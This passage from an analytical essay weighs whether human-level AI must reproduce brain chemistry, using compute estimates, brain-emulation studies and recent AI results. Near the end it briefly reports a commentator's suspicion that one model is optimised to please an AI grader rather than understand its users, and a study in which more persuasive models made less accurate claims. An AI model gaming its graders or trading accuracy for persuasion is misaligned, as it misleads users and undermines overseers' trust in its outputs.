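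His diagnosis is about control, and the incident suggests that AI can be very capable without anything like hunger. But some human work depends on holding to an aim for months while other people push against it, and a system that drops its objections so easily would do that work badly. If such steering proves necessary for the full range of human work, it would satisfy premise 2 but not premise 3, because what Zador wants engineers to copy is the arrangement, in which a few drives steer a large learning system. *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (Middlebrooks, 2024) also describes his idea that studying brain development could help engineers put an AI system's training in a better order.

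Design principles can still be hard to extract. Chen and colleagues (2015) found in *Sensory Detection of Food Rapidly Modulates Arcuate Feeding Circuits* that a well-studied group of hunger neurons in the hypothalamus quieten within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, before it has eaten anything. The neurons seem to respond to a prediction about food as well as to the body's current energy stores. A forum post, *Re SMTM negative feedback on negative feedback*, cites these neurons in objecting that a thermostat, which compares energy stores with a target and signals when they fall short, is too specific a model of how the brain does feedback control. An engineer who copied only the thermostat would miss much of how hunger works. Adding the prediction would take more research, but it wouldn't require simulating the chemicals these neurons release.

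## What the detail would cost in computing power and years

Premise 4 is that detailed modelling of the brain's chemistry is far off. Part of this claim concerns computing power, which simple arithmetic can test. Thagard's 2002 paper includes an estimate in reply to Kurzweil.

### Thagard's estimate, corrected

Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per connection per second to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which he expected a $1,000 computer to reach around 2020. Thagard instead treated each of the billion or so proteins in a neuron as a small processor, and put the number of processors in the brain at 10¹⁷. He then multiplied by a million, supposing that a neuron could influence a million others through hormones, to get 10²³ calculations per second.

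Thagard's number of processors is wrong even on his own assumptions. A billion (10⁹) times 100 billion (10¹¹) is 10²⁰, so his total should be 10²⁶. He also rounded Kurzweil's figure down to 10¹⁵. His published total is 100 million times Kurzweil's. With both numbers corrected, it is 5 billion times Kurzweil's, so the errors made his case look weaker than it was.

Thagard assumed that chip speeds double every 12 to 18 months. Getting from 2 × 10¹⁶ to 10²³ takes about 22 doublings, and getting to 10²⁶ takes about 32. Companies now build machines far larger than any $1,000 computer, so a second calculation can start from the largest of these.

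Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI data centers through satellite images and permits, lists Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest. It has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. One H100 can do about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per second, or FLOP/s, on numbers stored in 16 bits. The whole site can therefore do about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at most. (Epoch AI's own comparison uses less precise 8-bit numbers, which would double the figure.)

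*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers rose 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, doubling every nine months. About half of the growth came from using more chips and half from using better ones.

| Calculations per second | Years after 2020, from Kurzweil's figure, doubling every 12–18 months | Years after late 2026, from Colossus 2, doubling every nine months |
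|---|---|---|
| 10²³ (Thagard's printed total) | 22–33 | about 5 |
| 10²⁶ (the corrected total) | 32–48 | about 12 |

Computers would reach the corrected total between 2052 and 2068 on the slower trend and around 2039 on the faster one. Growth may have sped up since Pilz and colleagues wrote. Epoch AI found that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, though that estimate rests on only ten data points. At that pace, computers would reach 10²⁶ in a little over nine years.

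### Whether the growth can last

The electricity required makes the twelve-year figure hard to believe. A machine running at 10²⁶ FLOP/s would be nearly 70,000 times as fast as Colossus 2, which draws 1,246 megawatts. With today's chips, it would need about 85 terawatts, while the world generates about 3.5 terawatts on average. Pilz and colleagues found that computing per watt improved by 34% a year. After twelve more years at that rate, the machine would still need about 2.5 terawatts, or around 70% of the electricity the world generates now.

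Thagard's printed total of 10²³ would be easier to reach. After nearly five years of the same improvement, it would take about 22 gigawatts, roughly the output of 22 nuclear reactors. That is about ten times the power of the largest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin projected to be finished in 2028.

Construction plans also fall short of the trend. If the trend continues to 2030, the leading machine will run at 2 × 10²² FLOP/s and need 9 gigawatts, and Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main obstacle. The largest site now planned for that year has the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s, according to Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*, which is about a quarter of that speed. Companies may still announce bigger sites, but a forecaster should probably allow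 a decade for 10²³ FLOP/s and several decades for 10²⁶ FLOP/s. So if human-level AI needs the corrected total, premise 4 is true.

However, there is little reason to accept the total. Thagard allowed that it might be wrong to count every protein as a processor, and he said he did not know how many neurons one neuron can reach through hormones, so the million is only a supposition. He also assigned a million hormonal links to every protein, although he had introduced that number as the links from one neuron to others. With a million links for each of 10¹¹ neurons, there would be 10¹⁷ links. If each needs one calculation per second, as he seems to assume, the total is 10¹⁷ calculations per second, a billionth of 10²⁶.

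Counting proteins one by one is also wasteful if many of them are interchangeable. A cell has about 10,000 kinds of protein, so a model that recorded how much of each kind a neuron contains would need 10¹⁵ numbers for the whole brain instead of 10²⁰. This works for the same reason that the kettle calculation can use a temperature, but it fails if each protein's exact location in the cell matters.

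### How much would be enough

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith asked how much computing power would be enough to do any cognitive task that a brain can do. This question bears more directly on forecasts. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, was working for the funder Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. He compares the problem to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but a better design might need fewer.

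He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, which may be very hard to create. He gives less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. A single H100 reaches 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and Colossus 2 exceeds 10²¹.

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to do its tasks. The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thinks a neuron typically spikes between 0.1 and 1 times per second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses each second. He allows 1 to 100 operations per arrival, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Working out when each neuron fires takes about as much computation again, assuming 100 to a million operations per second per neuron. He thinks learning plausibly fits within the same range, but he is less sure of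 this.

A higher estimate comes from scaling up the seven-layer network that Beniaguev and colleagues used to imitate one neuron, which gives about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but doesn't treat it as strong evidence, partly because a smaller network might have been enough.

Carlsmith's functional method starts from a part of the brain whose work a computer can already do. Moravec had estimated that the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does the equivalent of 10⁹ calculations per second. The whole brain is a thousand to a million times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or something else, so it would do 10¹² to 10¹⁵. But Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, and it does a lot more. Artificial networks that predict the retina's signals need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which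 scales up to 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives these numbers less weight because the retina is more specialised than most of the brain and changes less with experience.

The limit method uses the brain's energy supply. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, according to a result in physics called Landauer's principle. The brain's 20 watts are therefore enough for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. If each calculation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot do more than that many calculations per second. By the same reasoning, Thagard's 10²⁶ calculations per second would take at least 300 kilowatts, 15,000 times the power a brain uses.

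Carlsmith doesn't consider this method conclusive. Imitating the brain could still take far more computation than the brain itself performs, as in Cao's example of two interacting proteins. The energy limit is therefore good evidence that a brain doesn't process 10²⁶ pieces of information per second, but much weaker evidence about how much computing power a molecular simulation would need.

The remaining method uses the rate at which parts of the brain send signals to each other as a guide to how much they compute. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly and does not vouch for the estimates.

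He warns that all these figures are rough. The experts he interviewed were not a representative sample, and he suspects that his way of finding them favoured people who expect lower requirements. It's also easier to show that some amount of computing power is enough than to show that less would not be enough.

### Why slow signals are cheap

The numbers above mostly cover spikes and synapses, while the biological-detail argument is about signals such as hormones and neuromodulators. Carlsmith groups these under "other signaling mechanisms", together with glia, electric fields, gases such as nitric oxide and direct electrical synapses. He accepts that some of them may matter to what the brain does, but doubts that they would add much to the computing power needed.

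His summary of the work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), starts from the idea that whatever happens inside a cell affects a task only by changing the signals the cell sends. A model can therefore leave out a chemical reaction as long as it gets those signals right. The other mechanisms also tend to be slower than spikes, less precise in where they act, or less common. It is also less clear that some of them affect the brain's tasks at all. Most of the experts who had a view did not expect these mechanisms to do the bulk of the brain's information processing.

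A slow signal is cheap because a simulation can update it less often. Suppose that 200 chemical signals affect every neuron, and that a model updates each of them once a second with one operation:

200 signals × 1 update per second × 10¹¹ neurons = 2 × 10¹³ operations per second

That is 2% of Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, or 2% of what one H100 can do. An update might take 100 operations, because the signals affect one another, but the total would still be only 2 × 10¹⁵, or about two H100s. The example also overstates the total by giving every neuron its own copy of every signal. A hormone that reaches a whole region at about the same strength needs only one number for the region, plus one for how strongly each type of cell responds.

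Fast chemistry costs more. If each neuron has a thousand internal variables, such as the amounts of different molecules, and the model updates them every millisecond, the sum becomes:

1,000 variables × 1,000 updates per second × 10¹¹ neurons = 10¹⁷ operations per second

This is the top of Carlsmith's range and a hundred times his central figure, but less than a ten-thousandth of what Colossus 2 can do. Even at 100 operations per update, the site could run more than a hundred such models at once.

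How often a model updates can matter as much as what it includes. In estimating the computing power needed for synapses, Carlsmith assumes that the computer does work only when a spike arrives. He points out that the total could grow 100-fold or 1,000-fold if each neuron had 100 or 1,000 separate branches that the model had to recalculate every millisecond. Those branches are part of ordinary fast signalling, so rapid events inside a neuron are a bigger concern for computing power than the hormones that reach it.

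### The price of each level of detail

The calculations for slow signals treat each neuron as one well-mixed container. A model needs much more computing power if it has to record where in the cell each molecule is. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford, estimated the computing power needed to emulate a human brain in real time at different levels of detail. The last column below is based on dividing their figures by the capacity of Colossus 2 and assuming that the largest machines keep doubling in speed every nine months.

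| What the emulation tracks | FLOP/s | Years from late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 0 |
| Spikes and the strengths of connections | 10¹⁸ | 0 |
| Electrical state of each small compartment of every neuron | 10²² | 2 |
| Amounts of 100 small molecules in each compartment | 10²⁵ | 10 |
| Amounts of 1,000 proteins and other molecules in each compartment | 10²⁶ | 12 |
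| The different states of groups of joined proteins | 10²⁷ | 15 |
| Where those groups are within each compartment | 10³⁰ | 22 |
| Random movements of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 54 |

The power problem makes the years in the lower half of the table far too short, and the last row is probably out of reach for any computer. According to AI Impacts (2015), participants in a workshop held by Sandberg and Bostrom thought the most plausible levels of detail were those needing 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵. The highest of these is ten million times the lowest. In Sandberg and Bostrom's projections, closing that gap would take 25 to 45 years, depending on how fast computers improve.

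The protein level comes to 10²⁶, which matches Thagard's corrected total only by coincidence, since he calculated his differently. It is a billion times the earlier sum of 10¹⁷, although both models include about a thousand chemical variables. The difference arises mainly because Sandberg and Bostrom divide each neuron into about 100,000 compartments. They also update the compartments ten times as often and allow 1,000 operations per update instead of one.

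Premise 4 therefore depends on which version of premise 3 a person accepts. Computers are already fast enough if thinking depends on how much of each chemical a cell contains, but far too slow if it depends on which proteins are in which state at each point of every dendrite. The experiments with neuromodulators described earlier mostly concern chemicals that reach many cells at once, so they support the kind of model that needs less computing power.

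A computer fast enough to run one emulation may still be too expensive. Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy a computer for the 10²² level by 2033 if supercomputers kept improving at the rate of the time, or by 2068 at the slower rate of ordinary computers. Affordability matters because some definitions of human-level AI include a price limit. In the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, for instance, the system may cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

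The hardware for the original Colossus, the leading machine in March 2025, cost about $7 billion and could do 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, according to Pilz and colleagues. Spread over four years, the cost is about $200,000 an hour. At this rate, excluding electricity, a system that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s costs about $1 an hour to run, one that needs 10¹⁷ costs $100, and one that needs 10²¹ costs $1 million.

If a professional costs $40 an hour, five times that is $200, so the first two would already qualify on price. The third would have to become 5,000 times cheaper. Pilz and colleagues' trends imply that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, so this would take around 30 years. A supporter of the biological-detail argument can therefore make a reasonable case for a long delay without claiming that AI must simulate single proteins. But that case assumes that human-level AI needs something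 like 10²¹ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith considers unlikely, and that nobody finds a cheaper way to get the same results.

### What the sums leave out

All these figures are for running a finished system, and training one takes much more computing. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition program that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing about 5 million games against itself.

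Extra detail can add much more computing time when a system needs a lot of training. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so running a 10¹⁵ FLOP/s system through thirty years of experience takes about 10²⁴ operations. Colossus 2 could do this in about 11 minutes at full speed. Adding enough chemistry to bring the system up to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would raise the time to 19 hours, which is still short. But if the system needed a thousand times as much experience, training would take eight days without the chemistry and more than two years with it. Nobody knows how much experience such a system would need, and the brain's chemistry might even reduce it by making learning more efficient. Carlsmith leaves this question to a separate project by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who used his estimates to forecast when training would become affordable.

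Memory can run out before processing speed does. Carlsmith notes that storing a model's numbers and moving them to where they're needed is often the real bottleneck in brain modelling. Storing the strengths of all the synapses in Eugene Izhikevich's brain simulation would have taken 10,000 terabytes, more than he had, so his program had to rebuild the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Slow chemicals need little memory as well as little processing. Storing 200 signals for each of 10¹¹ neurons, at two bytes each, takes 40 terabytes, but Sandberg and Bostrom's protein-level emulation would need about 10 million.

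Fast hardware is also useless without the right program. Thagard's example was his laptop, which could calculate 2 to the power of 100,000 in a couple of seconds. In that time he could only get as far as 2 to the power of 5, but unlike the laptop, he could understand language. Today's language models have made the comparison out of date, through better software as well as faster hardware. We can't tell from hardware estimates how long the next software advance will take, whether it requires a better way of learning or a counterpart to dopamine.

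Copying the chemistry directly requires knowing what to put in the model. Fairly simple models can reproduce the rhythms of the circuit in the crab's stomach, but Eve Marder told Carlsmith in an interview that the circuit's biological machinery also helps it move smoothly from one mode to another, and that most models cannot capture this. The circuit has about 30 neurons, so the obstacle is hardly a shortage of computing power. A model of the human brain with a thousand chemical variables per neuron would run easily on existing machines, but nobody has the measurements needed to set those variables.

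## How much detail brain simulations have needed

For very small animals, researchers already have many of the measurements a simulation needs. They can leave a detail out of a model and see whether the model still behaves like the animal, which is the most direct test of whether that detail matters.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) say in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Their candidates include glia, hormones, neuropeptides and direct electrical synapses, and they think the only way to find out is to compare models with experiments repeatedly. They also report that models still largely leave out neuromodulation, partly for lack of data, since researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of the hundreds of chemicals that modulate neurons. Most existing models are therefore tests of how much a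 brain's wiring can do without the chemistry that Thagard emphasised.

### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation much as Rapaport does, but add that an emulation reproduces the original's inner workings only at a chosen level of detail.

Their example of a mere simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make one up, while an emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

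Emulation is a matter of degree, so the report grades models on seven scales, including the accuracy of the wiring, how much connections can change, and neuromodulation. The neuromodulation scale runs from models with no modulators, through those with one, such as dopamine, to those with several interacting systems. The report also rates published models on ten dimensions. No model did well on all ten, and some features did not appear in any model.

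### The worm

*C. elegans* ought to be the easiest animal to emulate, because it has 302 neurons and its connectome has long been known. OpenWorm, a volunteer project begun in 2011, set out to simulate the whole animal cell by cell. It built a detailed virtual body and models of the neurons, but in its early demonstrations a programmed wave of muscle contractions, rather than the simulated neurons, moved the body. No model yet does everything a worm does.

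Later, less ambitious models have done better. In 2024, a team led by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence connected 136 simulated neurons to a simulated body, which wriggled towards food. The team had adjusted the connections until the correlations between pairs of neurons roughly matched those in recordings from real worms. The model reproduces one behaviour with fewer than half of the worm's neurons, so it is far from an emulation.

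A connectome has not been enough because it leaves out many of the numbers a simulation needs. An electron microscope can show that one neuron makes five synapses onto another, but not how strong they are, and in the worm it doesn't reliably show whether they excite or inhibit. Modellers have to estimate these values from recordings of activity, and the best recordings cover only about half of the worm's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues add that very different sets of values can fit the same recordings. They therefore want more experiments that switch neurons on or off and measure how the others respond, as Randi and colleagues did.

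Worm models may fail because they lack neuropeptides, which affect the worm's signalling. But most models also lack good values for the ordinary synapses, and that alone could explain their failure. The strength of a synapse depends on its molecules, yet a simulation may need only one number to represent it. We know from the worm that wiring alone is not enough, but not how much chemistry a good model would have to include.

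### The fly

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, but models of the fly's brain have worked better. Software can predict from microscope images which neurotransmitter each fly neuron releases, and therefore whether it probably excites or inhibits other cells.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses with one of the simplest equations for a spiking neuron:

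dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, g is the input it is receiving, and T is 20 milliseconds. Without input, the voltage drifts back to its resting value. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes and starts again from rest. Each spike that arrives through an excitatory synapse adds 0.275 millivolts to g, and each spike that arrives through an inhibitory synapse subtracts the same amount. Both effects fade over about 5 milliseconds. According to these equations, about 160 excitatory synapses have to act at the same moment to make a resting neuron spike.

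Every neuron in the model follows the same equation with the same values. The team took nearly all the values from earlier work on flies and adjusted only the 0.275 millivolts. The model leaves out the shapes of neurons, differences between receptors, direct electrical synapses, neuropeptides that act at a distance, and internal states such as hunger. It does not learn, and no neuron fires until the researchers activate some.

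They mostly studied feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons in the model made the correct motor neuron fire in every run. After the team randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, this happened in only 1 run out of 100, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

In a larger test, the team used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and checked whether the proboscis lifted. The model had predicted that 11 types would lift it, and 10 of them did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did. The model was therefore right about 95% of the types, but always predicting "no" would have been right about 87%, because only 14 types lifted the proboscis. Identifying 10 of those 14 with only one false alarm is more impressive than the overall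 accuracy.

Of the 164 predictions the team could check, 91% were correct, or 84% without the large test. Some of the correct predictions were surprising. For example, researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons attracted flies to low levels of salt, but the model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding, and experiments confirmed it.

The model's errors are also informative. It wrongly predicted that a cell type called Usnea has no role in starting to feed. The team suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, so in Usnea cells alone they disrupted a gene needed to make neuropeptides. The flies then behaved much as they did when the team silenced Usnea completely, which is good evidence that leaving out neuropeptides caused this error. Usnea connects directly to the neurons that sense sugar and water and may adjust how strongly they respond, which would make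 it a mode-setter. Other errors involved inhibitory neurons, which can't have any effect in a model where nothing is firing for them to inhibit.

Shiu and colleagues had earlier found that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and a few of the cells they connect to. If so, a modeller could add much of hunger's effect on feeding just by changing how strongly a handful of cells respond. Nobody has shown that this would work for all of hunger's effects on a fly.

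Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The connectome fixed which neurons connect and how many synapses they share, but it left 734 values unknown, such as how quickly each type of cell responds. The team found values that worked by training the network to estimate motion in film clips, without using any recordings of neurons.

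They trained 50 versions of the network and compared the ten best with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The median prediction of the ten was right about whether a cell responds more to light getting brighter or darker for all 32 cell types where experiments had established the answer. The networks also identified the cells known to detect motion. A network with the true wiring but random values still got brightness right but did badly on the direction of motion. Networks that treated all excitatory neurons as one type and all inhibitory neurons as another also made poor predictions. Differences between cell types mattered, but a few numbers per type were enough to represent them.

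Like the other fly model, this one leaves out neuromodulation and electrical synapses. Training may have partly made up for this by finding values that include some average effect of the missing chemistry. The model also performs only one of the visual system's many functions.

The 50 versions did not all work in the same way. In real flies, a cell type called T4c responds to upward motion. It did in some versions, but in others it responded to downward motion. The average error on the film clips was 5.297 for the versions with the correct direction and 5.316 for those with the opposite one, a difference of less than half a percent. A network can therefore do the task almost equally well with parts of its mechanism reversed. This makes it harder to copy a fly from its behaviour, but it doesn't matter if the goal is only to detect motion.

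### A fly in a virtual body

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to clean its antennae and ate. Gizmodo's *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind Uploading?* reports that Eon co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called it "a copy of a biological brain". If that were true, it would be strong evidence that a brain needs very little of its chemistry.

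Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) makes much smaller claims. The company combined Shiu's brain model, Lappalainen's visual model and an existing virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the software turns events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain model, and reads the activity of a few output neurons, which sets things such as the body's speed and direction. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The company compares this to predicting what a car will do from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. It chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body, and it says the visual model has little influence on what the fly does.

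The company also says that the demonstration largely leaves out learning, hormonal changes and internal states, and does not prove that the brain's structure alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour.

Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the body model already contains the walking and grooming routines, so the connectome mainly switches them on. A forum post, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, asks for evidence from inside the model, such as the compass signal seen in real flies, a patch of activity that moves around a ring of neurons as the fly turns. According to Gizmodo, Eon also claimed that its virtual neurons match the firing of real ones with 95% accuracy. But Shiu and colleagues write that the model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. If the 95% comes from their test of 106 cell types, it measures how often they correctly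 predicted whether a proboscis would lift.

In *The digital sphinx*, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington responded by connecting a simulation of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and training an artificial network to translate between the two. The fly walked, although worms have no legs. Srinivas Turaga, one of the researchers behind the visual model, says in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and is now Eon's head of engineering, agreed that Eon's simulation is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

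The worm experiment's peer reviewers point out that the team never tried a random or shuffled network in place of the worm's. Worms also crawl rhythmically, which might have helped the trained network produce walking. Despite these weaknesses, the experiment shows that realistic movement is poor evidence for a realistic brain. Eon's video adds very little to what Shiu and colleagues had already shown about feeding and grooming.

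Eon's model also lacked the fly's nerve cord, which does some of the work of a spinal cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* maps an adult fly's brain and cord together, and another such map led to a burst of amateur demonstrations in September 2026. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examines several of them. In one, a virtual fly plays a rhythm game, but its creator said it had trained too heavily on one song and couldn't play others. In other projects, so much training happens around the connectome that the fly's wiring hardly matters. Mineault, a neuroscientist, concludes that getting a faithful model to run all the way from sensation to movement is still an unsolved research problem.

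### Rats, mice and the quarrel over detail

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, founded the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to simulate brains from the bottom up, with realistic branches and electrical currents in every neuron. In 2009, he said a detailed model of the human brain was possible within ten years. Later that year, Dharmendra Modha's team at IBM announced a simulation with 1.6 billion neurons and almost 9 trillion synapses, roughly the scale of a cat's cortex. Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer and called the announcement a hoax. He objected mainly that Modha had reduced each neuron to a single point with no branches, which Markram thought left out nearly everything that matters.

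Markram was right that a network isn't equivalent to a cat's cortex just because it has as many neurons. Modha's model produced waves and rhythms of activity but none of a cat's behavior. But Markram's models didn't reproduce a rat's behavior either, so neither side could show whether the extra detail was necessary.

In 2015, Markram's team published its best-known model, which simulated about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex with some 31,000 neurons of 207 types and 37 million synapses. It reproduced several laboratory findings that the team had not used to build it. When they changed the amount of calcium around the cells, which affects how reliably synapses release neurotransmitter, the network switched between synchronised bursts and more irregular activity. This is a chemical effect, but the team needed only one extra number to represent it, as with air pressure in the kettle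 calculation. The model had no glia, neuromodulators or learning. The project later added brief effects of acetylcholine, dopamine and serotonin on certain types of cell.

Blue Brain ended in December 2024 without a working simulation of a mouse brain, let alone a human one. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* calls it a failed mega-project and doubts that adding more detail to biological models will by itself deepen insight. Calling it a failure undervalues the tools and data it left behind, but is fair if one judges the project by Markram's forecast.

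In 2013, Markram helped launch a larger effort, the Human Brain Project, with European Union funding. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow aims and its management, and Markram soon lost control of it. By the time the project ended in 2023, it had spent about €600 million and produced brain atlases and shared computing tools, but no simulated human brain.

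In 2020, researchers at the Allen Institute in Seattle came closer to testing what Markram and Modha were arguing about. They published two versions of a model of the mouse's primary visual cortex, each with about 230,000 neurons and the same wiring. In one version, the neurons at the centre of the model had realistic branches, while in the other every neuron was a single point. After tuning, the two versions matched the range of firing rates recorded in mice about equally well. So branches made little difference to that result, even though Beniaguev and colleagues needed a deep network to imitate one branched neuron exactly. This doesn't show that branches are unimportant for learning, because neither version learned anything.

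Spaun, a model that Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo published in 2012, used 2.5 million simple spiking neurons to do eight tasks. It recognised handwritten digits, remembered lists, completed number patterns and wrote its answers with a simulated arm. It could also learn from reward which of three options was best, using an error signal like the δ that describes dopamine. Eliasmith's group calculated most of the connection strengths needed for these tasks, so Spaun is weak evidence about how a real brain does them. But it did far more than the detailed models of cortex, even though its neurons were much simpler.

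Detailed models can now be much larger. In 2025, a Japanese and American team used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate an entire mouse cortex, with about 9 million branched neurons and 26 billion synapses. Each second of brain activity took about 32 seconds to compute. The model left out neuromodulators, changes in synapses and detailed sensory input. The team showed that computers can run a model of this size, but didn't test whether the model could recognise or learn anything.

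Simulations with simpler neurons need much less computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a whole mouse brain would need about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s if each neuron had no more than five compartments. A single modern chip can calculate that fast, but the model would need one to two terabytes of memory, and their example chip has 0.288 terabytes. Nobody has the data to fill in such a model either. The largest piece of mouse brain reconstructed in full detail is a cubic millimetre containing about 120,000 of the brain's roughly 70 million neurons. Modellers have to guess the rest of the wiring from statistical rules.

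### What failed copies show about AI

The fly results are good evidence that drastically simplified brain models can still predict some behaviour. A model with identical neurons and almost no chemistry correctly predicted much of how a fly starts to feed. Anyone who thinks brain simulations always need molecular detail has to explain its success.

But feeding and grooming are mostly innate, and a fly can start either within a second. Mineault points out that wiring is very similar from one fly to the next and largely determines what a circuit does, while in the mammalian cortex much more depends on learning. The experiments also provide little evidence about changes of internal state, which the models leave out. Human cognitive work depends heavily on learning and often involves sticking with a problem for months while tired or discouraged. No simulation described here has tested whether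 a brain could do this without its chemistry. A supporter of the biological-detail argument can therefore accept all the fly results and still expect the chemistry to matter for human thought.

The failures of Blue Brain and the worm models, sometimes given as a reason for pessimism about AI, mainly show that copying a brain is hard. Copying requires measurements that building a capable machine does not. For example, Lappalainen's networks did their task nearly as well when T4c responded to the wrong direction, which would be a serious flaw in an emulation. Slow progress may also partly reflect how little effort has gone into brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it.

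Markram's ten-year forecast was wrong, but it depended on copying a brain. Most of the forecasts described earlier concern AI systems that learn from data, and people can train those systems without knowing the strength of any synapse, even in a worm.

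## What AI systems do without the chemistry

Current AI systems have no hormones, neuromodulators or living cells, so each ability in which they match people counts against premise 2, the claim that a machine must reproduce what the chemistry does. Something in these systems, such as the reward signal used in training, may serve the same function as the chemistry. If so, a much simpler mechanism was enough, which counts against premise 3.

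Failures are harder to interpret, because an AI system that lacks hormones also lacks a childhood, a body and a lasting memory of its own experience. Blaming the missing chemistry makes sense only if the failure fits what the chemistry does and the other explanations fit worse.

### Language and persuasion

In 2002 Thagard could point to language as something he understood and his laptop didn't. Language models now translate, summarise and argue fluently, though they can still miss what a person meant. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but AI agents showed similar lapses on ShellBench, a test of everyday office and household tasks. They overlooked the need to collect a child from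 school in 79.5% of cases, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*.

Missing chemistry is a poor explanation for the problem Zvi describes, because he thought earlier models, which also had no hormones, had largely overcome it. He suspects that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which suggests that training is the cause.

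AI systems have outperformed experts at persuasion, which might seem to depend more on feelings because a persuader has to sense what the listener cares about. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

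*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), an earlier study of conversations with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, found that models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. So a machine may persuade people differently from the way a sympathetic friend does. It still matches human performance, although changing a stranger's mind in a conversation is easier than keeping a colleague's trust for years.

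### Unfamiliar problems

Thagard expected computers to struggle with any task that was not routine, because they had no emotions to direct their attention to what matters. Research-level mathematics is one test of this. When Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath problem collection, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. By September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the only one that no AI had managed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the score as 98%. Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the early and late scores are not strictly comparable, but corrections can't account for most of a rise that large.

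However, the AI systems did not choose these problems themselves, and a computer can check the answer to each one. There was also little evidence to begin with that mathematical ability depends on the brain's chemistry, so defenders of the biological-detail argument can concede mathematics without weakening their case much.

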